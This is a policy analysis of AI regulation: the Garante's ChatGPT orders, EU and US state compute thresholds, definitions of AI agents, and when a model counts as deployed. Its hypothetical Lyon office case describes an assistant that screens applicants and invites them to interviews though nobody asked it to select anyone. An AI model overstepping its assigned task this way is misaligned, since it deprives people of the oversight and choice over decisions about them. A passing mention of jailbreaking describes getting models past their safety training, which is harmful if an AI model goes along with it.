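When Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, intervened against ChatGPT in March 2023, one of its main complaints was about the model, but its order restricted the system. OpenAI supplied both. The Garante acted after a software bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, its urgent order temporarily limited all processing of data about people in Italy "through ChatGPT services". In its announcement, which the publisher Otto Schmidt reproduces as *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, the Garante also objected that it saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to "train" the algorithms.

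Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, a statement of 12 April 2023, lists the conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to publish clearer notices, check users' ages, and give people ways to object to the use of their data and to have false statements about them corrected or erased. It also had to name consent or "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for training on users' data. None of these conditions required OpenAI to retrain or withdraw the model, and ChatGPT was back in Italy by the end of the month.

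The Garante drew the boundary more explicitly when it fined OpenAI €15 million in *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024). It separated the handling of users' data in the ChatGPT service from the training of the GPT model, which also drew on web data about people who had never used the service. OpenAI argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to it when it gathered its training data, because it did not yet offer anything in the EU. The Garante held that the GDPR applied from 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that the company should have settled its legal basis for training by then. On this reasoning, releasing a system can bring the earlier work on its model under EU law.

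The same decision describes how OpenAI handles false statements about people. Where possible, it corrects them through further training, which changes the model. Otherwise, it blocks the information from appearing in ChatGPT's replies, which changes only the system. Another company running the same model without that block could still produce the false statement. Sun and colleagues point out that the boundary affects who can comply, because if a separate company had operated ChatGPT, it could have added a block but might not have been able to retrain the model.

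The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision on 18 March, so the case is no longer a precedent for any of this. Sun and colleagues' paper, dated the same day, doesn't mention the annulment. The court held that the Garante should have passed the case to the Irish authority, which had become OpenAI's lead regulator in February 2024. The court didn't rule on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training its model.

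### Limits of the component test

Sun and colleagues wrote their operational definitions for neural networks only. Under their test, the bank's hand-written rules for refusing loans would not count as a model because they have no trained parameters, although the OECD's wording allows for hand-built models. Sun and colleagues expect their framework to last at least five to ten years.

The paper also does not settle where the system ends and its environment begins. When the agency's chatbot books an interview, the calendar could be a component of the system or part of the environment the system acts on. The paper raises the same doubt about the data in a retrieval database, though elsewhere it treats a built-in database as a component.

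The test also doesn't establish when a changed model becomes a new one. It shows that a LoRA adapter changes the model and that a new prompt doesn't, but not whether the change is large enough to make the agency a model provider. The European Commission uses a threshold based on training compute for that question. The answer can be unclear even when the architecture changes. Sun and colleagues leave open whether replacing one of the simple mathematical functions between a network's layers, while keeping every weight, would create a new model.

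## Which models are singled out for stricter duties?

The EU and the three American states apply their heavier duties only to some models, chosen mainly by training compute. The EU's strictest class starts at 10²⁵ operations and the American laws start at 10²⁶, so a model between those thresholds can carry the heaviest duties in the EU and none in California.

### The EU's two classes

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition applies however the provider supplies the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

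The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model contains no numerical threshold. In July 2025 the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) added an indicative one, under which a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The draft had proposed 10²², according to the comparison by the law firm Orrick in *EU Commission* (2025). The Act's recitals treat a model as general if it has at least a billion weights and a large training set. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, where C is training operations, N is weights and D is training tokens, a model with a billion weights reaches 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

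The computing figure is only a guide. The law firm Freshfields explains that a model that only transcribes speech or sharpens images is not a GPAI model, even if a lot of computing went into it, while a model below the figure can still qualify if it is versatile enough. The guidelines don't bind courts, but LexisNexis (2025) expects the Commission to base its enforcement on them.

Providers of GPAI models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of GPAI models "with systemic risk", a class defined in Article 51, must also test for that risk and reduce it. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced GPAI models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the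 Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, including the number of weights, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. This factor is unrelated to how the model was trained and doesn't settle the designation by itself.

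### Foundation models, frontier models and large developers

California's SB 53 defines a "foundation model" as an AI model that its developer trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and made adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it begins to train one, so it can have duties before the model is finished. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use materially the same thresholds.

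"Foundation model" and "GPAI model" describe nearly the same thing. California defines its term by how the developer built the model and what the developer intended, while the EU defines its term by what the model can do. A model designed for one purpose that turned out to be good at many could therefore meet the EU's definition but not California's.

The $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" frontier developer includes the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control), according to the National Law Review. A frontier developer that earns $40 million is therefore large if a retail group with sales of $30 billion controls it, but not if the group only holds a small stake.

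In California, a frontier developer's duties depend on its revenue. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), even a frontier developer below the revenue threshold must produce a transparency report covering details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that a large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments in the report and follow a safety framework. The EU's thresholds do not depend on revenue.

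The table applies these rules to six invented models. It assumes that each developer has trained no other model and that all three state laws are in force.

| Invented model | Training compute | Developer's revenue last year | EU: GPAI model? | EU: systemic risk? | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small chatbot | 5 × 10²² | $10 million | possible, but below the indicative figure | only by designation, if it is a GPAI model | not covered |
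| Speech transcriber | 5 × 10²⁴ | $3 billion | no, too narrow | no | not covered |
| Mid-sized chatbot | 5 × 10²⁴ | $3 billion | yes | only by designation | not covered |
| Large chatbot | 5 × 10²⁵ | $3 billion | yes | presumed | not covered |
| Start-up's very large chatbot | 2 × 10²⁶ | $80 million | yes | presumed | frontier model, lighter duties |
| Established company's very large chatbot | 2 × 10²⁶ | $3 billion | yes | presumed | frontier model, full duties |

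The rules differ most on the large chatbot. Its developer's revenue is six times the states' threshold, but revenue alone doesn't bring a company under their laws.

### What goes into the total

A developer usually trains a model in stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, teaches it to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A law that counted only pretraining would leave out much of the training that makes a model useful.

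SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer makes afterwards. If pretraining takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations and reinforcement learning takes another 3 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which puts the model over the 10²⁶ threshold for a frontier model. The EU has a separate test for models modified by a different company, which compares the added compute with a third of the original.

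The EU's rule for totaling the computing used is broader than SB 53's. Recital 111 counts computing used across "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, and gives pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as examples. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, which is training material written by another AI model.

The difference matters most for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose a teacher with 500 billion weights generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer trains a student with 70 billion weights on them. Generating each token takes only two operations per weight, the number needed for a prediction.

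| Activity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing the training text | 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Training the teacher on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |

The student's own training is well below 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding the compute used to generate the synthetic data brings the total to 1.42 × 10²⁵, which is enough for the EU's presumption of systemic risk. The recital doesn't mention distillation or say whether the teacher's training also counts. Including it would raise the total to 5.9 × 10²⁵. If the student's developer bought the text from another company, it might not know the size of the teacher and so couldn't calculate the total.

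New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. A later amendment brought the Act's definitions closer to those in California's SB 53, which have no such clause. SB 53 doesn't make clear whether generating synthetic data to train a distilled model is part of a "training run". A developer could argue that it isn't, and a regulator could answer that the data was generated only for training.

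### Frontier models below the frontier threshold

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier of what AI can do, used under 10²⁶ operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes the further remark that "in many cases they used considerably less". It also reports a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage.

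Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, not all, so it doesn't establish how the law classifies any particular one. It does show that a model can be among the most capable in the world without being a "frontier model" under the statute. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had reported that outside analysts put only a few models above 10²⁶, and it expected other major laboratories to cross that threshold soon. Some may have done so, but a laboratory can evidently also make progress below it.

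A developer's duties under SB 53 depend on which models it has trained. A company with $2 billion in revenue might release three models trained with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and one trained with 2 × 10²⁶. The largest model would make the company a large frontier developer, which must publish a safety framework. But SB 53 requires the framework and the transparency reports only for frontier models, so the company may leave out the other three. A rival whose largest model used 7 × 10²⁵ operations would have none of these duties, even if its best model performed just as well.

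Under the AI Act, all four models would exceed 10²⁵, so the presumption would apply to each. The EU's lower figure therefore leaves more room for efficient training. Kaplan's statement doesn't show whether the Claude models are above or below 10²⁵. A total that meets the Californian definition may also leave out synthetic data that the EU would count.

Kaplan also writes that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders often multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed actually used and the length of the training run. For example, 25,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers would perform 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at 40% of full speed. Chips of this kind work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, so the total at the same level of use would be 1.7 × 10²⁶. The statutes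 count both kinds of operation equally, so an outsider who knew the size of the data centre and the dates of the run still couldn't tell whether the model was over the threshold.

A regulator would need the developer's own records, because outside estimates of training compute could be far off. The commenter Vladimir Nesov had estimated that one family of Claude models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. After the disclosure, Nesov replied to backslashN with a revised estimate that assumed the true figure was four times lower.

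### Is compute a good test?

With those records, a compute threshold is easy to apply. A developer chooses the number of weights and the amount of text before training begins, so it can calculate most of the total compute in advance and prepare for its duties. The libertarian think tank Reason Foundation says in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that the compute and revenue thresholds give SB 53 a clear and narrow scope.

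Compute also roughly indicates the cost of training. If a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second runs at 40% of that speed and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. Reaching the EU's thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²³ would cost about $14 million and $140,000. These figures leave out staff and failed experiments, but they show why nearly all start-ups and university laboratories fall below a threshold of 10²⁶, while many would exceed one of 10²³.

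The main objection is that the same amount of computing produces better models every year. Reason Foundation uses a rule of thumb that training efficiency doubles every 16 months. On that assumption, the compute needed after t months to match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations is

C(t) = 10²⁶ × 2^(−t/16)

After four years it is 1.25 × 10²⁵, an eighth of the original figure. A fixed threshold would miss new models as powerful as the ones it was meant to catch, and still cover older, less efficient ones. Kaplan's view that better methods account for most of the recent growth in capability suggests the problem is at least this serious.

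Whether legislators should respond by lowering the threshold depends on the risk they want to address. If they are worried about a fixed level of danger, such as a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. If they are worried about the unknown behaviour of the most advanced models, it should track the compute used by leading developers, and may have to rise as they use more. The AI Act mixes the two approaches. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds a fixed threshold, which the Commission can amend without a new law.

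A compute threshold can also miss risks that have little to do with capability. The Carnegie Endowment notes that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek would have fallen below 10²⁶ in 2025. But US government tests found them far more vulnerable than comparable American models to hijacking and to "jailbreaking", in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety training. These results are evidence of weak safeguards rather than greater power to cause harm, though a weakly protected model can be the more dangerous one in practice. In SB 53, as archived by AGORA, California's legislators acknowledged the general problem, finding that smaller companies or models behind the frontier may need further legislation.

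### Other ways to choose

The most direct way to keep a numerical threshold from becoming outdated is to let a regulator adjust the rule's scope. A July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly describes a version of SB 53 that would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. By September, according to a later Assembly analysis (2025), legislators had removed that power and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. The state's technology department can now only recommend changes to the legislature.

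The EU's power to designate individual models goes further, because it lets the Commission apply stricter duties to an efficient model without changing the rule for everyone else. But the Commission first has to learn that the model deserves attention, and developers of models below the 10²⁵ threshold have no duty to notify it. Designation is also harder for companies to predict. Still, a compute threshold supplemented by designation is better than a threshold alone, since Kaplan's disclosure describes the kind of model that the threshold can miss.

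A proposed Californian ballot measure would create a commission to regulate companies whose systems exceed a "commission-defined capability threshold", according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature. The companies would also have to meet tests of scale. The text of the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* lists a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million in annual spending on AI research, more than 500 AI staff, and 10²⁶ operations or a figure that the commission sets. Company safety policies already use capability thresholds, but a legal threshold needs tests that developers can't easily manipulate, and the results may come too late to affect training.

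Another candidate is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits based partly on loss, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computing, so it is a closer measure of capability than computing alone. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in capability once fully trained.

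California may also rely less on thresholds. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. The standards would apply even to efficient models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But the legislature would have to decide which companies count as AI companies and how much of the testing a ten-person start-up should pay for.

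## What is an AI agent in rules and standards?

Engineers call software an AI agent if it takes actions, such as sending a rejection letter rather than only drafting it. A company can give software this ability by connecting a model to email, a calendar or a bank account, which doesn't change the model's training compute.

The EU's AI Act doesn't define "AI agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a deliberate choice by legislators, who wanted a definition of "AI system" that would still apply as technology changed. The draft European standards that support the Act don't use agents as a separate category either.

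Suppose the recruitment agency gives its chatbot access to the applicant database, email and a calendar, and tells it to fill Friday's interview slots. Software sends the model this goal and a list of the tools. The model replies with text naming a tool and what to do with it, such as searching the calendar for free hours. The software runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which writes the next command. This loop continues until the slots are full or the software reaches a limit on the number of steps. The agent's abilities depend largely on the tools and permissions the agency has given it.

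### One agent, two regulated objects

The AI Act regulates the model and the system separately when an agent is built on another firm's general-purpose model, as with the agency's chatbot. The model's developer has the duties for the model, and the agent's provider has those for the system. Nannini and colleagues add that the agent's provider must obtain the developer's documentation and account for the model's known limitations in its own risk management. A company that supplies both the model and the agent has both sets of duties.

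The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an official FAQ answer, takes the same approach. The Commission says an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and have some form of interface, which makes it an AI system. It says it can't be more precise because people use "agent" for different things. It considers the existing definitions sufficient, but describes its view as preliminary.

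The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and tool use, among other factors, when deciding whether to designate it as having systemic risk.

An agent's classification under the Act depends on its purpose, as with any AI system. Nannini and colleagues point out that most agents share the same basic design, but one that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties.

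### What the official definitions require

A February 2026 OECD working paper by Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto defines "AI agent" and "agentic AI" separately. According to the OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to achieve specific goals. "Agentic AI" generally refers to several coordinated agents that divide a task and pursue complex objectives over long periods.

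Data protection authorities use the terms differently. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) suggests that agentic AI is a system that joins language models to other tools and can probably plan, reason, act and learn. *Mind the Gap*, a survey by Osmond and Jego (2026), reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, reserves "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents. The survey is also the source of the wording below from New Zealand, New South Wales and a 2025 European Commission report on the agent industry.

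| Document and term | Agents required | Autonomy | Tools | Memory | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, "AI agent" | one | automated | not mentioned | not mentioned | its goals |
| OECD, "AI agent" | one | a degree | as needed | not mentioned | specific goals |
| OECD, "agentic AI" | several | minimal supervision | through its agents | not mentioned | complex objectives |
| EDPS, "agentic AI" | several | no step-by-step instruction | yes | persistent | overarching goals |
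| Commission report, "agentic AI" | several | minimal human intervention | not mentioned | not mentioned | sets goals itself |
| ICO, "agentic AI" | no minimum | increased | yes | in some summaries | open-ended tasks |
| New Zealand, "agentic AI" | one | performs tasks autonomously | yes | not mentioned | tasks for a user or another system |
| New South Wales, "AI agent" | one | little or no human input | yes | yes | a goal |

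NIST's 2023 framework doesn't define agents separately and covers them as AI systems. Singapore's 2020 general AI framework doesn't define them either, though Singapore has since issued a separate framework for agentic AI.

The most important practical difference between definitions of agentic AI is how many agents they require. The agency's interview scheduler is agentic AI in New Zealand and under the ICO's description, but only an AI agent under the OECD's. If the agency splits it into three agents, one to read the calendar, one to write the emails and one to coordinate them, it becomes agentic AI for the OECD and the EDPS too, even though its capabilities are the same. A company policy that required extra approval for "agentic AI" in the EDPS's sense would therefore not cover a single agent with access to the payroll.

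None of these descriptions creates a legal duty by itself. The ICO says its reports on emerging technology are neither guidance nor formal regulatory expectations. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) notes that the ICO also uses "agent" on its own very broadly, for software or a system that can carry out processes. The bank's hand-written loan rules could count as an agent under that wording.

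Memory appears in fewer definitions than tools do. The law firm Stevens & Bolton's *Agentic AI* (2026) includes it in a summary of the ICO's position, but Slaughter and May's list doesn't. The Chilean centre of the French research institute Inria (2026) distinguishes short-term memory within one conversation from long-term memory kept between conversations. With only short-term memory, the scheduler loses an applicant's request for wheelchair access once the conversation ends, but with long-term memory it may still have the request months later, when a different client is hiring.

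All the definitions mention autonomy or automation, but few explain how to measure it. The OECD paper offers a scale of four levels, which the trade publication PPC Land describes. Applied to a rejection email, the levels would be:

- no action: the agent recommends rejecting the applicant, and a recruiter decides and writes the email
- low: the agent drafts the email and sends it only if a recruiter approves
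- medium: the agent sends the email after an hour unless a recruiter stops it
- high: the agent sends the email without involving anyone

The autonomy scale applies best to single actions, since the same agent might book interviews on its own but need approval to reject a candidate. A definition that assigns one level of autonomy to a whole product would hide this difference.

### How sound is *Mind the Gap*?

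Osmond and Jego compared eleven public and private documents with technical material from six developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They conclude that none of the eleven describes agentic AI accurately and identify four recurring errors. The documents describe software as if it had a human mind, confuse agency with the number of agents, treat autonomy as a matter of degree, and mistake stored text for learning. As a result, they argue, regulators look at an agent's apparent reasoning when they should examine its tools, permissions and surrounding code.

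The survey's sample does not fully support its conclusion. One of the eleven documents is a bank's press release, and another is an academic working paper about AI that obeys treaties. The survey relies on Singapore's 2020 framework and leaves out the OECD's February 2026 paper, which directly addresses the confusion over numbers. Several of the documents, including NIST's framework and the AI Act, were never meant to define agents. The lack of a definition in them shows a gap in coverage, but not that the drafters misunderstood the technology.

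Osmond and Jego are right about the number of agents as a matter of engineering, because a single model in a loop, with permission to change a live database, can do more damage than a dozen models that only exchange messages. But the EDPS and the OECD also have a term for the single agent, so their choice of label is not an error in itself. It becomes one if a rule covers "agentic AI" and leaves out "AI agents". CEDPO, a confederation of European data protection organisations, avoids this problem because its description of agents covers both single systems and multi-agent ones.

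The objection to levels of autonomy is less convincing. Osmond and Jego are right that adding a loop changes a program's structure. But the loop's owner can then require approval for every action, only for payments above €500, or for nothing at all, and these differences affect the risk. Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition refers to "minimal human intervention", which is also a matter of degree. It describes agents as perceiving context and planning, although the paper criticises governments for using such language.

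Osmond and Jego's point about memory is correct for the model but not for the whole system. An agent's weights normally stay fixed, and what looks like learning is often software that saves text and puts it into a later prompt. From this, they infer that the system "has not changed at all". But if the scheduler saves a note that a client prefers applicants who live nearby, and then offers those applicants the first interviews, the system treats people differently even though the model is the same. Nannini and colleagues count this kind of accumulated memory as adaptiveness under the AI Act, which is the more useful reading for someone who loses an interview because of it.

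Suppose a company takes an openly available model, adds a loop and connects it to a database. If it puts the resulting agent into service under its own name, it is the system's provider under the Act. Osmond and Jego also claim that the Act has no clear way to assign responsibility for such agents, but they describe the provider as the creator of the underlying model. Their criticism is stronger where an agent starts doing something that neither its builder nor its user planned.

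### When several agents count as one system

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, treat several AI systems as a single system for high-risk classification if they form part of a larger system and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This stops a provider from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting its product into harmless-looking parts. The draft applies the same principle to agents that act together, as long as their linked actions serve "an intended high-risk purpose".

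A recruitment product might use four agents, one each to extract qualifications from CVs, summarise them, score the applicants and book interviews. The extracting agent's narrow task might qualify for an exemption if the agent worked alone, but its output feeds the scores, so it belongs to the high-risk system. The booking agent could stay outside that system if it is separable and only finds times for people a recruiter has already chosen. If it gave the best slots to applicants with certain qualifications, it would be part of the selection. Asking a recruiter to approve the final list wouldn't take the product out of the high-risk class, because under the draft human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose.

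The number of agents can also differ from the number of models. All four agents could run on one rented model, each with its own prompt and tools. There would then be one general-purpose model, four agents and, for classification, one high-risk system. If the scoring agent were switched to a different model, there would be two models but still one system.

The rule works less well when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose an applicant's personal agent negotiates an interview time with the agency's agent, which then consults an agent run by the employer. Nobody designed the three as one product, and they share no instructions stating an intended purpose. Treating them as one system would make it hard to say who provides it, but assessing each one alone could miss harm caused by their interaction. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, cites an episode in which algorithms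 temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion of market value although no single system had malfunctioned. It also reports a warning in Singapore's framework for agentic AI that one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others.

The guidelines are not binding, and in November 2026 they still existed only as the May draft, according to *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, an article on the German law blog Digitalisierung & Recht. The consultation ran until 23 July. The compliance software company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

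### The assistant that nobody assigned to hiring

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), an issue paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, presents a harder case. Its series received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how broadly the Commission reads the rules. The paper starts with a general chat assistant that its provider has not marketed as a high-risk system. A company that uses the assistant to build a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, as the recruitment agency would.

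It is less clear whether the company becomes a provider if it gives the assistant to all its employees. Human resources staff still rank applicants themselves, but some ask the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. Schnurr doubts whether these uses are close enough to selection to make the company a provider. If they were, many ordinary users of general-purpose assistants would become providers of high-risk systems.

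In the last version of the case, the assistant's provider adds tools and planning. The assistant can now work across the company's information systems, and may contribute to a high-risk purpose even though nobody deployed it for one. For example, a manager might ask it to get the new Lyon office ready by March. It finds that the office has three vacancies, opens a mailbox with 60 applications, compares them with the job descriptions and invites eight people to interviews. It has permission for each step, but nobody asked it to select applicants.

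Article 25(1)(c) of the AI Act makes someone a provider if they modify a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. "Intended purpose" means the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. In the Lyon case, it is hard to find anyone who modified that purpose. The provider added general tools and may have told customers not to use them for hiring. The company bought an office assistant, and the manager asked for a working office. The assistant carried out the selection, but software can't be a provider.

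In this case, regulators also lack a baseline to compare later uses with. A high-risk system normally goes through an assessment before release that records its purpose, but a general assistant does not. Schnurr concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks the Commission to explain how it applies to them.

The European Commission's draft would close part of this gap by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk from the start if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising promoted them. If the assistant's provider had advertised it as able to "handle any task in your company", it could therefore be the provider of a high-risk system even before the Lyon manager used the assistant.

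The gap remains when a provider clearly excludes hiring in all its materials. A regulator could argue that the manager changed the purpose by setting a goal that plainly required recruitment. That argument is reasonable for "fill three vacancies" but weaker for "get the office ready". The regulator could also argue that the company adopted the new purpose once it noticed the invitations and let the assistant continue. This second argument would give companies a reason to respond when they discover such behaviour, but also a reason not to look for it.

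Nannini and colleagues suggest that providers of general-purpose agents either restrict their use by technical as well as contractual means, or design them for the strictest rules that could foreseeably apply. A technical restriction would have worked in the Lyon case, because an assistant without access to the applications mailbox could not have compared the applicants. But it would have made the assistant less useful to the human resources staff who had legitimate reasons to search that mailbox.

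### Who is responsible for an agent that users configure?

Many agents are unfinished when they reach the buyer, who writes the instructions, connects the accounts and decides which actions need approval. The table summarises several common arrangements that *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung* discusses.

| Arrangement | Provider of the system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A company buys a finished agent and uses it at work | the vendor | the company |
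| A company builds an agent on a rented model and sells it under its own name | the company | customers who use it at work |
| A company builds an agent for its own staff | the company | the company |
| A company uses a general agent to assess job applicants | possibly the company, as provider of a high-risk system | the company |
| A private person uses an agent for personal phone calls | the vendor | nobody |

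Configuration alone doesn't normally make the buyer of an agent its provider. A recruiter who connects an agent her agency bought to her calendar and writes "never book before nine" is using it as the vendor intended. If she writes "rank applicants by experience and reject the bottom half", which also needs no technical skill, the agency may become the provider of a high-risk system.

A company may not know that its employees have set up AI agents. Spain's data protection authority uses the term "BYOAgentic" for employees who do this through simple interfaces outside the company's normal controls, PPC Land reports. Since an employee who sets up an agent at work acts for the employer, the employer would probably have the provider's duties, including documenting the system.

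Private use creates the opposite problem, because there is no deployer. Since 4 November 2026, xAI's Grok Bot has been able to make phone calls for users in the United States. According to the blog Digitalisierung & Recht, Grok Bot's terms make the user the "caller of record" and solely responsible. Under the AI Act, a private person using such an agent for personal calls would have no deployer's duties, but the provider would keep its own. The exception is narrow, and the blog warns that the Act would apply even to someone using the agent for a club.

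### Do agents need a category of their own?

The case for keeping the existing categories is that an agent's risks depend mostly on where it works and whom it affects. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider should begin by listing everything its agent can do, the data and systems it can reach, and the people it may affect. Deciding whether the product is an "agent" adds little to that list. A legal category for agents could also do harm, since sellers would have a reason to design or describe products to fall just outside it. If the definition required several cooperating agents, for example, a seller could combine them into one.

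Regulators can also write rules for agents without creating a new category. The AI Act requires providers to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and in July 2026 the Commission issued guidelines on this duty. Digitalisierung & Recht, relying on early analyses, reports that an agent acting for someone should also disclose whom it represents, and that calling it an "assistant" would not be enough.

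Nannini and colleagues are less confident that the existing duties can be met in practice. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply with the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace. They also cite the think tank The Future Society, which says the technical standards will "likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Osmond and Jego go further and propose revising the legal definitions with engineers so that the definitions refer to loops, tools and permissions.

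A new definition of "agent" would help the EU less than its supporters hope. The Act already covers the Lyon assistant as an AI system, but the heavier duties depend on an intended purpose, and calling the assistant an "agent" would not show who intended it to select applicants. A more direct remedy would be to make whoever gives an agent access to a sensitive system, such as a file of job applications, responsible for checking what the agent does there. The Commission could address part of this in the separate guidelines it is preparing on Article 25, but a new duty would need legislation.

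The argument that existing categories are enough doesn't apply in California, New York and Illinois, because their frontier AI laws place no duties on a company that builds an agent on someone else's model. Adding a definition of "agent" to these laws would have no effect unless legislators also made the companies that build or operate agents responsible for them.

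## When does an AI count as deployed?

A developer can use a new model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. In everyday speech, OpenAI could have "deployed" GPT-4 at the start or end of those six months. A legal duty needs a more exact starting point, and the EU, the American states and the standards bodies have chosen different ones.

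### Which event counts

The AI Act mainly uses three terms from EU product law to set when its rules apply. Their definitions appear in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text. "Making available on the market" means supplying an AI system or a general-purpose AI model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Placing on the market" is the first time this happens. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or for the provider's own use in the EU.

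If a vendor in Lyon starts selling a CV-ranking chatbot in March, it places the chatbot on the market that month. A reseller that adds the chatbot to its catalogue in May makes it available. A recruitment agency that builds its own chatbot puts it into service when its recruiters start using it, even if nobody outside the agency ever receives it.

"Putting into service" applies only to systems. The Act covers a general-purpose AI model only once it is supplied on the market, which causes most of the difficulty with models that a laboratory does not release.

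Under California's SB 53, deploying a model means giving a third party access to it mainly for a purpose other than developing or evaluating it. New York and Illinois use largely the same test. SB 53 doesn't require commercial activity, so a charity that gave away a frontier model would be deploying it in California, but in Europe it could argue that it had not placed the model on the market.

The technical standards treat deployment as a stage in a system's life cycle. In NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, "deploy and use" comes after engineers have verified and validated a system and before routine operation and monitoring. It includes piloting the system, checking that it works with older software and preparing staff for the change. ISO/IEC 22989 also puts deployment between validation and operation. Neither document requires users to be outside the organization, so a laboratory that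 gives its own engineers a coding assistant has deployed it in this sense. Company safety policies define deployment in their own ways.

| What happens | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | NIST and ISO life cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers test a new model in a sealed environment | disputed | not deployed | before deployment |
| Staff in Dublin start using an in-house assistant for daily work | system put into service; position of the model disputed | not deployed | deployed |
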